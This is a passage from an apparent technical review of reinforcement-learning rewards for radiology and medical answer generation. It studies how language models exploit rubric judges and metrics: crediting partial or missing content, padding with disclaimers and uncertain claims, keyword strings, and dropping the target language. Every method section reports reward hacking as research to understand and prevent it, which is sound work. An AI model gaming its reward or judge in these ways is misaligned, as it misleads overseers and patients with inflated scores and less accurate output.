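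The concise models were still better than the original. With DPO, GREEN rose from 0.249 to 0.325 and the average of four CheXbert F1 scores rose from 47.9 to 51.4. But when the team chose the preference pairs by BERTScore, which has no medical content, the F1 average rose to 53.7. They suggest that over-optimisation against GREEN may explain the difference. But the order reversed on the newer CheXagent-2, with 56.4 for GREEN and 55.0 for BERTScore. That model's reports also grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words, but the extra words were not necessarily padding, because the reference reports were about as long. These are single training runs, and the only clinical check was one radiologist's marking of reports on three X-rays.

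### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising rubric score comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, each with an automatically generated rubric. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A second pair of runs used science questions. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the trained models' answers against the same rubrics. On medical answers the model wrote before GRPO training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

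Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so the reward was the share of the total weight that the judge marked as met. A rubric can still discourage something by making its absence a criterion, such as containing no medically incorrect statements.

The team saved the model every 25 training steps and asked what it had just learned to get credit for. The exploitation rate at checkpoint t is

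E(t) = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

with both sums taken over all criteria and test prompts. Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Suppose the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the first. The exploitation rate is then 50%. If even one panel model had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero.

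With the weak medical judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%. In the science runs, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. When the team repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

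The starting rate of 39% is compatible with the judge agreeing with the panel on 83% of criteria, because the untrained model satisfies only about a quarter of a typical medical rubric. The judge's errors in the model's favour amount to just 10.3% of all criteria, but they make up roughly a third of the credit the model receives.

The exploitation rate also seems to rise partly because the model runs out of real improvements, so most of the new credits are mistakes. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then levelled off, while the training judge's score kept rising. The self-internalization gap, a signal in the model's own word probabilities, stopped improving at about the same point. On HealthBench, the weak-judge model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strong-judge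 model finished at 31.6%.

The panel is also made up of models, so its verdicts can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with medical experts' marks on about 3,200 criteria. The panel members' macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail") ranged from 79.7 to 80.9. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, scored 76.3. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. The rise under the weak judge is harder to explain this way, because the panel would have to make steadily more mistakes in one run but not in the other.

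The panel could also be too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes an experiment in which models trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge that evaluated them. If that happened here, the measured exploitation rates are too low. Each configuration also had only one training run, although the results agreed across two subjects and three model sizes, which makes a fluke less likely.

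### Three kinds of judge error

The four main runs contained 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion as newly met and the whole panel disagreed. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described what the training judge had failed to check. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups.

In 36.0% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. One criterion required at least three items, each with its own explanation, but the judge gave full credit for several relevant examples. It did this even though the grading instructions required every judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing.

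In another 34.6%, the judge credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. In a medical example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient with a stent asks how often to come in for check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines vary by region, without asking or giving a schedule, and the judge marks the criterion as met.

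The remaining 29.4% were failures of precision, in which the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of a specific claim. For example, one medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge would make this error if it accepted a remark that pregnancy affects blood volume.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics is difficult in general. The similarity may be partly an artefact, because they had told GPT-5.4 to leave all medical content out of its descriptions, which would make different mistakes look more alike.

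Fan and Yoon tested credit for missing content more directly. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet one criterion, while leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini kept 82.0% of its original credits, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini kept 69.8%. In a control, GPT-5.5 removed generic statements and left the required content, and the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 points more than removing generic statements did. If GPT-5.5 failed to delete some of the required content, these figures overstate the problem.

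Models can use similar tricks on judges that compare a diagnosis with a known answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case to try to get a match, which could produce diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex. Its judge also favoured diagnoses vague enough to fit many diseases. To prevent this, the paper proposes checking the model's answer against the alternative diagnoses that the original case mentioned and ruled out. If the answer also matches most of those, the judge treats it as too vague and the model is penalised.

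### How much does the judge's quality matter?

A weak judge differs from a strong one in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which flaw the model exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added single flaws to isolate their effects. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, rewarding each answer with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature.

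Without a bonus, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for answers that praised themselves, the score fell to 36.1, below the starting point. Bonuses for particular words and for phrases of blessing led to scores of 44.4 and 43.2. The researchers ran eight such settings, four on HealthBench and four on a set of general instructions. In two of them, the model never exploited the bonus, and the researchers suspect this is because it too rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers.

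This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of two judges. But a large bonus for one clear-cut feature is an extreme case, and the experiment does not measure how often a real judge's biases do this much harm.

There is also evidence that an imperfect judge is often good enough. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on HealthBench with a range of judges and had three frontier models score the results. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.45 when trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as its judge and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. It scored only 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, although that judge agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok did. How often a judge errs on a fixed set of answers therefore seems to be an unreliable guide to how well it will train a model.

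This tolerance had limits. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the weakest judge ended well below its starting score. The 8-billion-parameter model also ended up worse than it started when its judge was a copy of the original model, even though that judge agreed fairly well with the frontier models.

These findings may be more consistent with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than they appear, because Plesner and colleagues trained for only about 100 steps. At step 100, Mahmoud and colleagues' models trained with weak and strong judges were only about one point apart on HealthBench, but by step 450 the gap was almost four points. A step involves different amounts of data in the two studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a weak judge is safer in a short run than in a long one. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking, and they warn that their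 results may not hold over longer training.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge that applied every criterion correctly would still reward the wrong answers if the criteria were incomplete. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the base model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models chose the better answer once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

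The same judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Using a stronger judge during training reduced the harm but did not remove it. In a separate comparison of all four runs, the medical model's overall rating fell by 2.26 points when it was trained with the weak judge and by 0.95 when it was trained with the strong judge.

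The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral, because their instructions favoured short, accurate answers. They had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. They also scored factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more, so an answer that doubles in length with the same proportion of errors gets a lower rating. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, since a patient may act on any false statement, but doctors did not rate these answers and might have weighed completeness differently.

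The problem probably arises because the rubrics mainly reward what an answer includes. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to foresee every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Almost half of the total weight was for stating specific facts. Criteria that require the absence of errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%.

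Consider a model deciding whether to add a sentence. Let p be the chance that the sentence meets a new criterion of weight w, and q the chance that it breaks a criterion of weight v that the answer currently meets. Adding it raises the expected reward if

pw > qv

The rubric puts so little weight on errors that v is often zero, and then any sentence with some chance of earning credit is worth adding. This encourages a model to include uncertain claims, whereas training on RadGraph F1 led RadVLM to leave out uncertain findings. Even a criterion that forbids incorrect statements provides little protection once an answer contains one, because further errors lose no more credit on that criterion. The base model met the criteria for correctness only 36.2% of the time, so most of its answers had no credit left to lose on them.

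The training results fit this account. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those to almost any answer. The score on the correctness criteria rose slightly, to 39.1%, although the rating for factual correctness fell. Both can happen because an answer that goes from two errors to five fails an all-or-nothing criterion both times.

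Mahmoud and colleagues also followed the same prompts through training to see which changes occurred together. As answers met more of the presence criteria, they became longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, rather than because each claim was less reliable.

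These correlations do not prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline. Adding all the credits into one total, which lets extra content make up for errors, may have contributed just as much. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for support in HealthBench, where the presence criteria carry only 76.1% of the weight. On those prompts the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and they describe the weaker effects as consistent with the better balance. But this was the same model, trained on the original rubrics, so the balance of HealthBench's criteria cannot have influenced what it wrote. A simpler explanation for the smaller drop is that its answers grew by a factor of only 1.7 on those prompts, compared with 2.8 on the original ones. A proper test would train the same model again with more of the weight on avoiding errors, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for future work.

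## How are fluency and factual accuracy combined in one reward?

Overlap scores and clinical metrics have different faults. A string of medical keywords can get a high RadGraph F1 despite a low BLEU score. A report that copies the radiologist's phrasing but denies the only finding can do well on BLEU and badly on disease labels. A mixed reward combines both kinds of score, in the hope that an exploit will then have to score well on every term at once.

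The usual mix is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and it asks for slightly less than that. If rewriting a report changes the first score by Δ₁ and the second by Δ₂, training favours the new version whenever

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ > 0

Every weighted sum therefore allows compensation. An exploit can lower one term and still increase the total reward if it raises the other term by more, after weighting.

Mixing works best when the terms are wrong on different texts, because the correct term can then offset the wrong one. It doesn't correct errors the terms share. In the earlier example of the small left pleural effusion, the report that denied the effusion scored 0.88 on BLEU and 0.8 on RadGraph's entities. The accurate paraphrase scored zero on BLEU and, on a similar markup, would score about 0.7 on the entities, so any weighted sum of the two scores is higher for the denial. CheXbert F1 ranks this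 pair correctly, with 0 for the denial and 1 for the paraphrase, but adding it at equal weight would only bring the two reports roughly level.

### The first mixed rewards

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, set the pattern for later work. They wanted reports that mentioned what the radiologist had mentioned and did not contradict it. Their first factual reward, fact_ENT, deals with the mentioning. A program marks the medical entities in both reports, and the reward is the F1 score of the match:

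fact_ENT = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Entity matching alone gives credit for the word "effusion" in a sentence that rules one out. The second reward, fact_ENTNLI, therefore adds natural language inference, in which a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For each entity, the program takes the sentence that contains it and uses BERTScore to find the most similar sentence in the other report. The entity counts if it also occurs in the other report and the two sentences do not contradict each other. It also counts if the other report's sentence entails the one containing the entity, even when the exact word is missing from the other report, so synonyms can count.

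The inference model labelled only 53.3% of radiology pairs correctly when it was trained on general clinical sentences. Adding 6,000 radiology pairs labelled by simple rules to the training data raised this to 77.8%, so the factual term still relied on a model that mislabelled more than a fifth of pairs.

Miura and colleagues then combined three losses:

L = 0.01 L_imitation + 0.495 L_BERTScore + 0.495 L_fact

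L_imitation is the ordinary next-word loss. The other two losses come from self-critical sequence training, one with BERTScore as the reward and the other with fact_ENT or fact_ENTNLI. That method scales each update by the difference between the score and a baseline, so adding the two losses is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the two scores, as long as both use the same sample. The imitation loss keeps some probability on radiologists' wording, much as a KL penalty would. Its strength is hard to judge from its weight of 0.01, because the loss and the rewards are in different units.

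Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, kept this method and its weights but replaced the factual term with RadGraph F1, testing each of its simple, partial and complete variants. RadGraph labels observations as present, absent or uncertain, so no inference model is needed to distinguish a denied effusion from a reported one.

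Delbrouck and colleagues wrote that they needed BERTScore and the imitation loss because a reward for entities alone encourages a model to discard grammar. They gave an example that ends "pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis", but they don't say whether a trained model produced it.

### What the factual term added

The table gives both teams' results on MIMIC-CXR. CheXbert F1 pools the decisions on five common findings.

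| Model | Rewards added to imitation | BLEU-4 | CheXbert F1 | fact_ENTNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 10.5 | 44.7 | 24.4 |
| 2020 | BERTScore | 12.2 | 54.9 | 33.0 |
| 2020 | BERTScore + fact_ENT | 11.1 | 56.7 | 34.8 |
| 2020 | BERTScore + fact_ENTNLI | 11.4 | 56.7 | 37.9 |
| 2022 | None | 10.5 | 44.8 | 26.8 |
| 2022 | BERTScore + simple RadGraph | 11.4 | 59.4 | 42.7 |
| 2022 | BERTScore + partial RadGraph | 11.4 | 62.2 | 43.3 |
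| 2022 | BERTScore + complete RadGraph | 11.6 | 51.4 | 40.9 |

Miura and colleagues reported an F1 gain of 22.1 points over R2Gen, the best earlier system they tested. Their model was already 10.1 points ahead after imitation alone. Adding BERTScore to the reward contributed another 10.2 points, and then adding the factual reward contributed only 1.8.

The two factual rewards differ in their effects on precision and recall, which F1 combines into one number. Compared with BERTScore alone, fact_ENT raised recall from 67.5 to 73.2 and left precision unchanged at 46.3, while fact_ENTNLI raised precision to 50.3 and lowered recall to 65.1. Checking for contradictions made the model report fewer diseases that were not in the reference, as Miura and colleagues had intended.

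The RadGraph rewards did better than the earlier ones. The two teams' models had almost the same CheXbert F1 after imitation training, but training with the partial score raised the later model's F1 to 62.2. That model also scored higher than the 2020 model on fact_ENTNLI, the reward the 2020 model was trained on. On Open-i, a smaller collection from Indiana that neither team used for training, its CheXbert F1 was only slightly higher, at 49.1 against 48.3 for the better of the earlier rewards. Two radiologists compared reports from the partial-score and fact_ENTNLI models and, on average, preferred those from the partial-score model.

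Neither team tested mixing as a defence, which would require training one model on the factual reward alone and another on the mix, with everything else equal. Delbrouck and colleagues also did not train a model on BERTScore alone, so some of their gain may not come from RadGraph. Miura and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare 100 pairs of reports, but the model they tested was trained without a factual term. The radiologists preferred it to R2Gen in 36.5% of comparisons, preferred R2Gen in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the rest.

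A comparison across studies gives more encouraging evidence for mixed rewards. RadVLM collapsed when Gundersen and colleagues trained it on the complete RadGraph score alone. Delbrouck and colleagues combined the complete score with BERTScore and imitation, and it still raised CheXbert F1 by 6.6 points, although it was the weakest of their three RadGraph rewards. They think it was too strict, since only 20.4% of the model's relations fully matched the reference, whereas 38.7% met the partial score's looser criterion. Mixing with the partial score also didn't shorten the reports, whose median length was 7% below the radiologists', compared with 25% below for the imitation model. However, the model and training method also differed from RadVLM's, so the extra terms may not fully explain the better results.

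Repetition is one of two faults that neither term prevented. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Quality and Diversity through Reinforcement Learning* describes the reports from both approaches as repetitive and lacking in diversity, and Miura and colleagues removed repeated sentences from their printed examples to make them readable. The reward formulas allow this because repeating a matching entity never lowers the entity score, and BERTScore compares each repeated word with its best match in the reference, so a second copy of a good sentence barely lowers the score.

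The other fault is false certainty. Where a radiologist wrote that mild edema could not be excluded, the fact_ENTNLI model wrote "There is mild pulmonary edema." In the partial-score RadGraph model, recall of uncertain observations fell from 3.0% after imitation to zero, and 30% of the words the reference marked as uncertain came out as definitely present or absent. RadGraph has a label for uncertainty, but radiologists rarely use it. A hedge is therefore less likely to match than a flat statement, so the policy learns to avoid hedging. BERTScore evidently did too little to prevent this.

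### How RadCliQ sets its weights

Both teams split the reward equally between wording and facts without testing other splits. RadCliQ instead fits its weights to the errors that radiologists counted. With s for each component score, it has the form

RadCliQ = c₀ + Σ cₖ (sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ put the components on a common scale, and c₀ and cₖ are the fitted coefficients. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, the CheXbert component compares the vectors that CheXbert produces for the two reports, so it changes gradually instead of jumping when one label flips. Another review, *Faithful AI in Medicine*, describes a simpler version with only BLEU and RadGraph F1.

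RadGraph F1 agreed more closely with radiologists than any other individual metric, but it was also the only reward that ruined RadVLM. How well a metric ranks ordinary reports is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. The same caution applies to RadCliQ's coefficients, because radiologists' error counts on ordinary reports cannot be used to determine how much weight BLEU needs to prevent a policy from learning to exploit the reward.

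### Six rules applied to two reports

The table compares the ways of mixing on the two candidate reports that Guo and colleagues used to illustrate reward inversion. The readable report has a RadGraph F1 of 0.500 and a BLEU of 0.167, while the keyword string has a RadGraph F1 of 0.750 and a BLEU of 0.029. In the table, G is RadGraph F1, B is BLEU, and z is a score standardised within the pair.

| Form | Reward | Readable report | Keyword string |
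|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | ½G + ½B | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| Standardised sum | z(G) + z(B) | 0 | 0 |
| Product | G × B | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Gate | B + G if B ≥ 0.1, otherwise B | 0.667 | 0.029 |
| Capped bonus | B + min(G, 0.5) | 0.667 | 0.529 |
| Penalty | G, minus 0.3 if any word immediately repeats | 0.500 | 0.450 |

The equal-weight average still prefers the string. The string gains 0.250 on RadGraph F1 and loses only 0.138 on BLEU, so BLEU needs a weight w large enough that

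0.138w > 0.250(1 − w)

which means more than about 64% of the total. The string is nearly the worst text imaginable by BLEU's standards, but BLEU scores for sound reports are so low that it has little left to lose.

Standardising removes the difference in scale. With only two reports, the better one on each score gets +1 and the other gets −1. If each report is better on one score, they tie at equal weights, and the readable report would score higher with any weight above 50% on BLEU.

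Multiplying the two scores makes the reward depend on the ratios between reports' scores. The string's RadGraph F1 is 1.5 times the readable report's, but its BLEU is just over a sixth of the readable report's, so its product is about a quarter as large. Rescaling either score doesn't change that ratio, so the scores don't need common units. However, a zero on either term makes the whole product zero. The accurate paraphrase of the effusion report has a BLEU of zero, so a product would reward it no more than gibberish, and a gate on BLEU would reject it too. Products and gates are safest when the fluency term measures fluency, but BLEU measures similarity to one radiologist's wording.

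The direction of a gate matters as well. The gate in the table gives no credit for entities until the wording passes. If it were reversed, so that BLEU counted only once RadGraph F1 reached 0.4, the string would pass and lead by 0.779 to 0.667. With a capped bonus, the level of the cap matters just as much. Capping RadGraph F1 at 0.5 removes the string's advantage, but a cap of 0.75 would restore it.

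A penalty is the simplest of these to explain and the easiest to evade. It has to exceed the 0.250 that the string gains on RadGraph F1, and it catches only the fault it was designed for. A policy could evade it by shuffling the keywords so that no word directly follows itself. The threshold, the cap and the penalty in the table all suit this one pair, but a developer setting them before training would not know which exploit the policy would find. Hein and colleagues' length-controlled GREEN score applies a penalty by multiplication, and they designed it only after finding the padding.

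### Why nominal weights can mislead

Suppose GRPO samples just these two reports and uses the weighted sum as the reward. At equal weights, the string scores only 0.056 higher than the readable report, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the string an advantage of +1 and the readable report −1. Raising BLEU's weight from 50% to 64% changes neither advantage. At 65% the signs swap, and training favours the readable report as strongly as it had favoured the string.

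Larger groups behave less abruptly but follow the same logic. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each term of a summed reward correlates with the advantage that GRPO computes from it. For very large groups and terms that are uncorrelated with one another, and with weights included, the result is

corr(rᵢ, A) = wᵢσᵢ / √(Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of term i within the group. A term's influence thus depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. If every report in a group gets the same CheXbert labels, the CheXbert term contributes nothing to that update, even with 95% of the weight.

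This matters for clinical scores because their spreads differ so much. Guo and colleagues found that CheXpert F1 varied widely among reports on the same X-ray, while RadGraph F1 was relatively stable. If the standard deviations were 0.30 for CheXpert F1 and 0.03 for BLEU-4, then with equal weights the advantage would have a correlation of 0.995 with CheXpert F1 and 0.10 with BLEU-4. BLEU-4 would need 91% of the weight to have equal influence. In practice the two scores often agree, which reduces the effect, but a developer who weights fluency and accuracy equally may still be training almost entirely on accuracy.

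In the clearest demonstration, Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, rewarding both accuracy and readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model stopped using Japanese altogether and wrote simple English, which scored well on readability because it contains no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Two other models also lost some accuracy after training, but GPT-4o-mini still preferred their output to that of the original models.

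Their remedy is to standardise each reward within the group before adding:

A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ)

With each reward standardised separately, the Llama model improved slightly on both and won 68.8% of comparisons. Some GRPO variants leave out the division by the standard deviation, but this doesn't replace separate standardisation, because the division rescales the total without changing the balance between the terms. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the model's outputs were not in Chinese after ordinary GRPO, compared with 70.7% after the variant without division and 5.6% after separate standardisation.

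Once developers know the exploit, a simple penalty against it can work about as well. When Ichihara and colleagues heavily penalised any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese, only 1.2% of ordinary GRPO's outputs failed the check, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. Separate standardisation with the same penalty reached 74.0%.

Standardising within each group magnifies small differences, so if four reports differ in BLEU by a thousandth, those differences count as much as a real disagreement about a diagnosis. A fixed scale avoids this. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and found no reward hacking with that method either. However, it performed slightly worse and depends on the training data resembling the data used for the estimate. RadCliQ also uses fixed scaling.

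Giving two rewards equal influence can also mean that the model learns very little. Ichihara and colleagues combined a general quality score that favours long answers with a reward for matching the reference's length. When the two were standardised separately, the model's scores on both barely changed, which they consider the right outcome for conflicting goals. This is similar to the tie between the readable report and the keyword string, where the two standardised terms cancel and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

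In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardise the rewards separately before applying the weights. They found that the weights could still fail when one goal was much easier than the other. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was easy, and cutting the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Only a cut to 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint.

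Liu and colleagues found a larger effect when they used a gate that gave credit for length only if the answer was correct. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, the same gate raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were then too long.

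Their rule makes the easy reward depend on the hard one. Fluent wording is probably the easy part for a policy that has already learned radiologists' prose, so the rule would withhold credit for wording until the findings are right. This reverses the gate that stops the keyword string, and it guards against a likelier failure, a well-written report that leaves out the effusion.

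## Do mixed rewards improve reports on measures they were not trained on?

A policy trained on a sum of scores will usually raise that sum, whether or not its reports improve. Held-out metrics are a harder test because the policy was not directly trained to raise them. X-rays from another hospital are harder still because both the patients and the radiologists' usual wording differ. The most convincing evidence comes from blinded readings, in which radiologists grade reports without knowing which model or person wrote them. Most of the evidence comes from three recent systems, none of which has been tested in all four ways.

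EditGRPO, from September 2025, has the simplest reward, the unweighted sum of RadGraph F1, CheXbert micro-F1 and RaTEScore. For each X-ray, the model wrote five reports, and a program made an edited copy of each, replacing, deleting or adding a sentence so that the copy agreed better with the reference. Zhang and colleagues trained the model by comparing all ten reports.

UniRG is much larger. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (January 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions. In the first epoch, the reward was a weighted sum modelled on RadCliQ, with weights of 0.370 for BERTScore, 0.253 for the similarity of CheXbert vectors, 0.377 for RadGraph F1 and zero for BLEU. In the second epoch, they added CheXprompt, a judge that counts clinical errors. A report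 with n errors earned an extra 0.5 / (n + 1).

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (November 2026) describes the third system, ARIVE, which examines selected regions of the X-ray and writes out its reasoning before the report. Its reward has four terms: how well the model locates those regions, CheXbert agreement in the reasoning, CheXbert agreement in the report, and the average of the three RadGraph variants. The developers standardise each term separately within the group and then average the results, much as Ichihara and colleagues recommend.

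### Scores that were part of the reward

All three systems beat supervised fine-tuning on most of the scores they trained on. In a UniRG experiment limited to MIMIC-CXR, for example, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised BERTScore from 0.421 to 0.449 and RadGraph F1 from 0.236 to 0.267. Some studies offer little evidence beyond such gains. In *MRG-R1*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct formatting and agreement on CheXbert labels, and supported the method with an F1 score for agreement on clinical labels.

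Liu and colleagues also trained separate models on individual metrics, a comparison that most work on mixed rewards lacks. The combined reward gave more balanced gains and the best RadCliQ score. But RadCliQ is almost the same weighted sum that the first epoch maximised, so a model trained on the whole sum has an advantage over models trained on its parts. The result confirms that the terms can rise together, though it is much weaker evidence that the reports improved or that any single-metric model had been hacking its reward.

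### Held-out metrics

The EditGRPO reward did not include GREEN, so GREEN is the best check on that system. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR. The last three rows all use the same three-part reward.

| Training | CheXbert micro-F1 | RadGraph F1 | RaTEScore | GREEN (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.543 | 0.358 |
| Then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.296 | 0.541 | 0.350 |
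| Then GRPO without dividing by standard deviation or length | 0.547 | 0.296 | 0.546 | 0.363 |
| Then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.383 |

Ordinary GRPO scored slightly below the fine-tuned model on GREEN, and GRPO without the two divisions scored only slightly above it. About four-fifths of EditGRPO's gain came from adding the edited reports. All three methods used the same reward, so the choice of metrics explains little of the improvement. The edits also insert sentences that radiologists wrote, so EditGRPO partly trains the model to imitate radiologists, as fine-tuning did.

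On ReXGradient, a collection from 79 medical sites in the United States, the pattern was almost the reverse of reward hacking. GREEN, which was not a training reward, was higher after EditGRPO than after fine-tuning alone (0.476 against 0.443), while the sum of the three trained scores was slightly lower (1.303 against 1.314). The drop was in RadGraph F1, which fell from 0.329 to 0.299. Zhang and colleagues point out that this metric is sensitive to exact wording, which supervised fine-tuning teaches directly, and the model trained only by fine-tuning had an extra epoch of it.

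They compared different mixtures only on IU X-Ray, the small Indiana collection also known as Open-i, and without the edits. Training on RaTEScore and RadGraph F1 lowered CheXbert macro-F1 from a baseline of 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding CheXbert micro-F1 to the reward raised macro-F1, the metric most similar to it, to 6.1%, but slightly lowered GREEN, which was held out. A macro-F1 of about 5% means that these models missed nearly all the rarer findings, so the result may not hold for a competent model.

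ARIVE's developers left GREEN and SRR-BERT, an F1 score over 55 radiology labels, out of the reward. Reinforcement learning raised GREEN from 0.320 to 0.360 and SRR-BERT from 0.501 to 0.515. Part of the GREEN gain recovered an earlier loss, because a model fine-tuned on reports alone, without the reasoning, had scored 0.335. The improvement over that model was still statistically significant.

They also removed the reward terms one at a time, using MIMIC-ABN, a subset of MIMIC-CXR with only abnormal studies. Removing the RadGraph term lowered SRR-BERT from 0.441 to 0.417, close to the 0.410 the model scored before reinforcement learning. Removing the CheXbert term for the report lowered it to 0.428. This suggests that the terms contribute different things, although the differences are small compared with the full system's 95% confidence interval on this test set, 0.405 to 0.477. No run used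 only one term, so the experiment cannot show whether RadGraph F1 alone would have ruined this model as it ruined RadVLM.

The least encouraging held-out result comes from UniRG. Liu and colleagues trained one version with a mixed reward of BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, leaving CheXprompt as a held-out measure. The number of errors CheXprompt found in that version's reports fluctuated during training and did not consistently fall. It declined steadily only when CheXprompt was part of the reward.

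By CheXprompt's count, the full system made fewer errors than earlier models. It made four or more errors in 14.8% of its reports, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa, an earlier chest X-ray model. But it had trained on CheXprompt, so part of that advantage may come from learning which errors CheXprompt misses. UniRG also beat earlier models on RaTEScore, which it had not trained on. RaTEScore matches medical entities, as RadGraph F1 does, so it is a fairly lenient test for a model trained on RadGraph F1.

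A single reward can also improve a measure it was not trained on. When Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM, rewarding GLEU alone raised the model's GREEN score slightly more than rewarding the composite RadCliQ did.

Mixed rewards also do not reliably prevent reports from getting shorter. In *Aligning Findings with Diagnosis*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write its findings and then a separate list of disease labels. The reward had five terms: the accuracy of the findings, the accuracy of the labels, the agreement between the two, correct formatting, and the BERTScore of the findings. CheXbert macro-F1 for the findings rose slightly, from 36.4% to 37.0%, but BLEU-4 fell from 0.130 to 0.112 and ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.376. The team attributes these falls to "length collapse", in which the model learned to write brief diagnostic statements much shorter than radiologists'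 findings.

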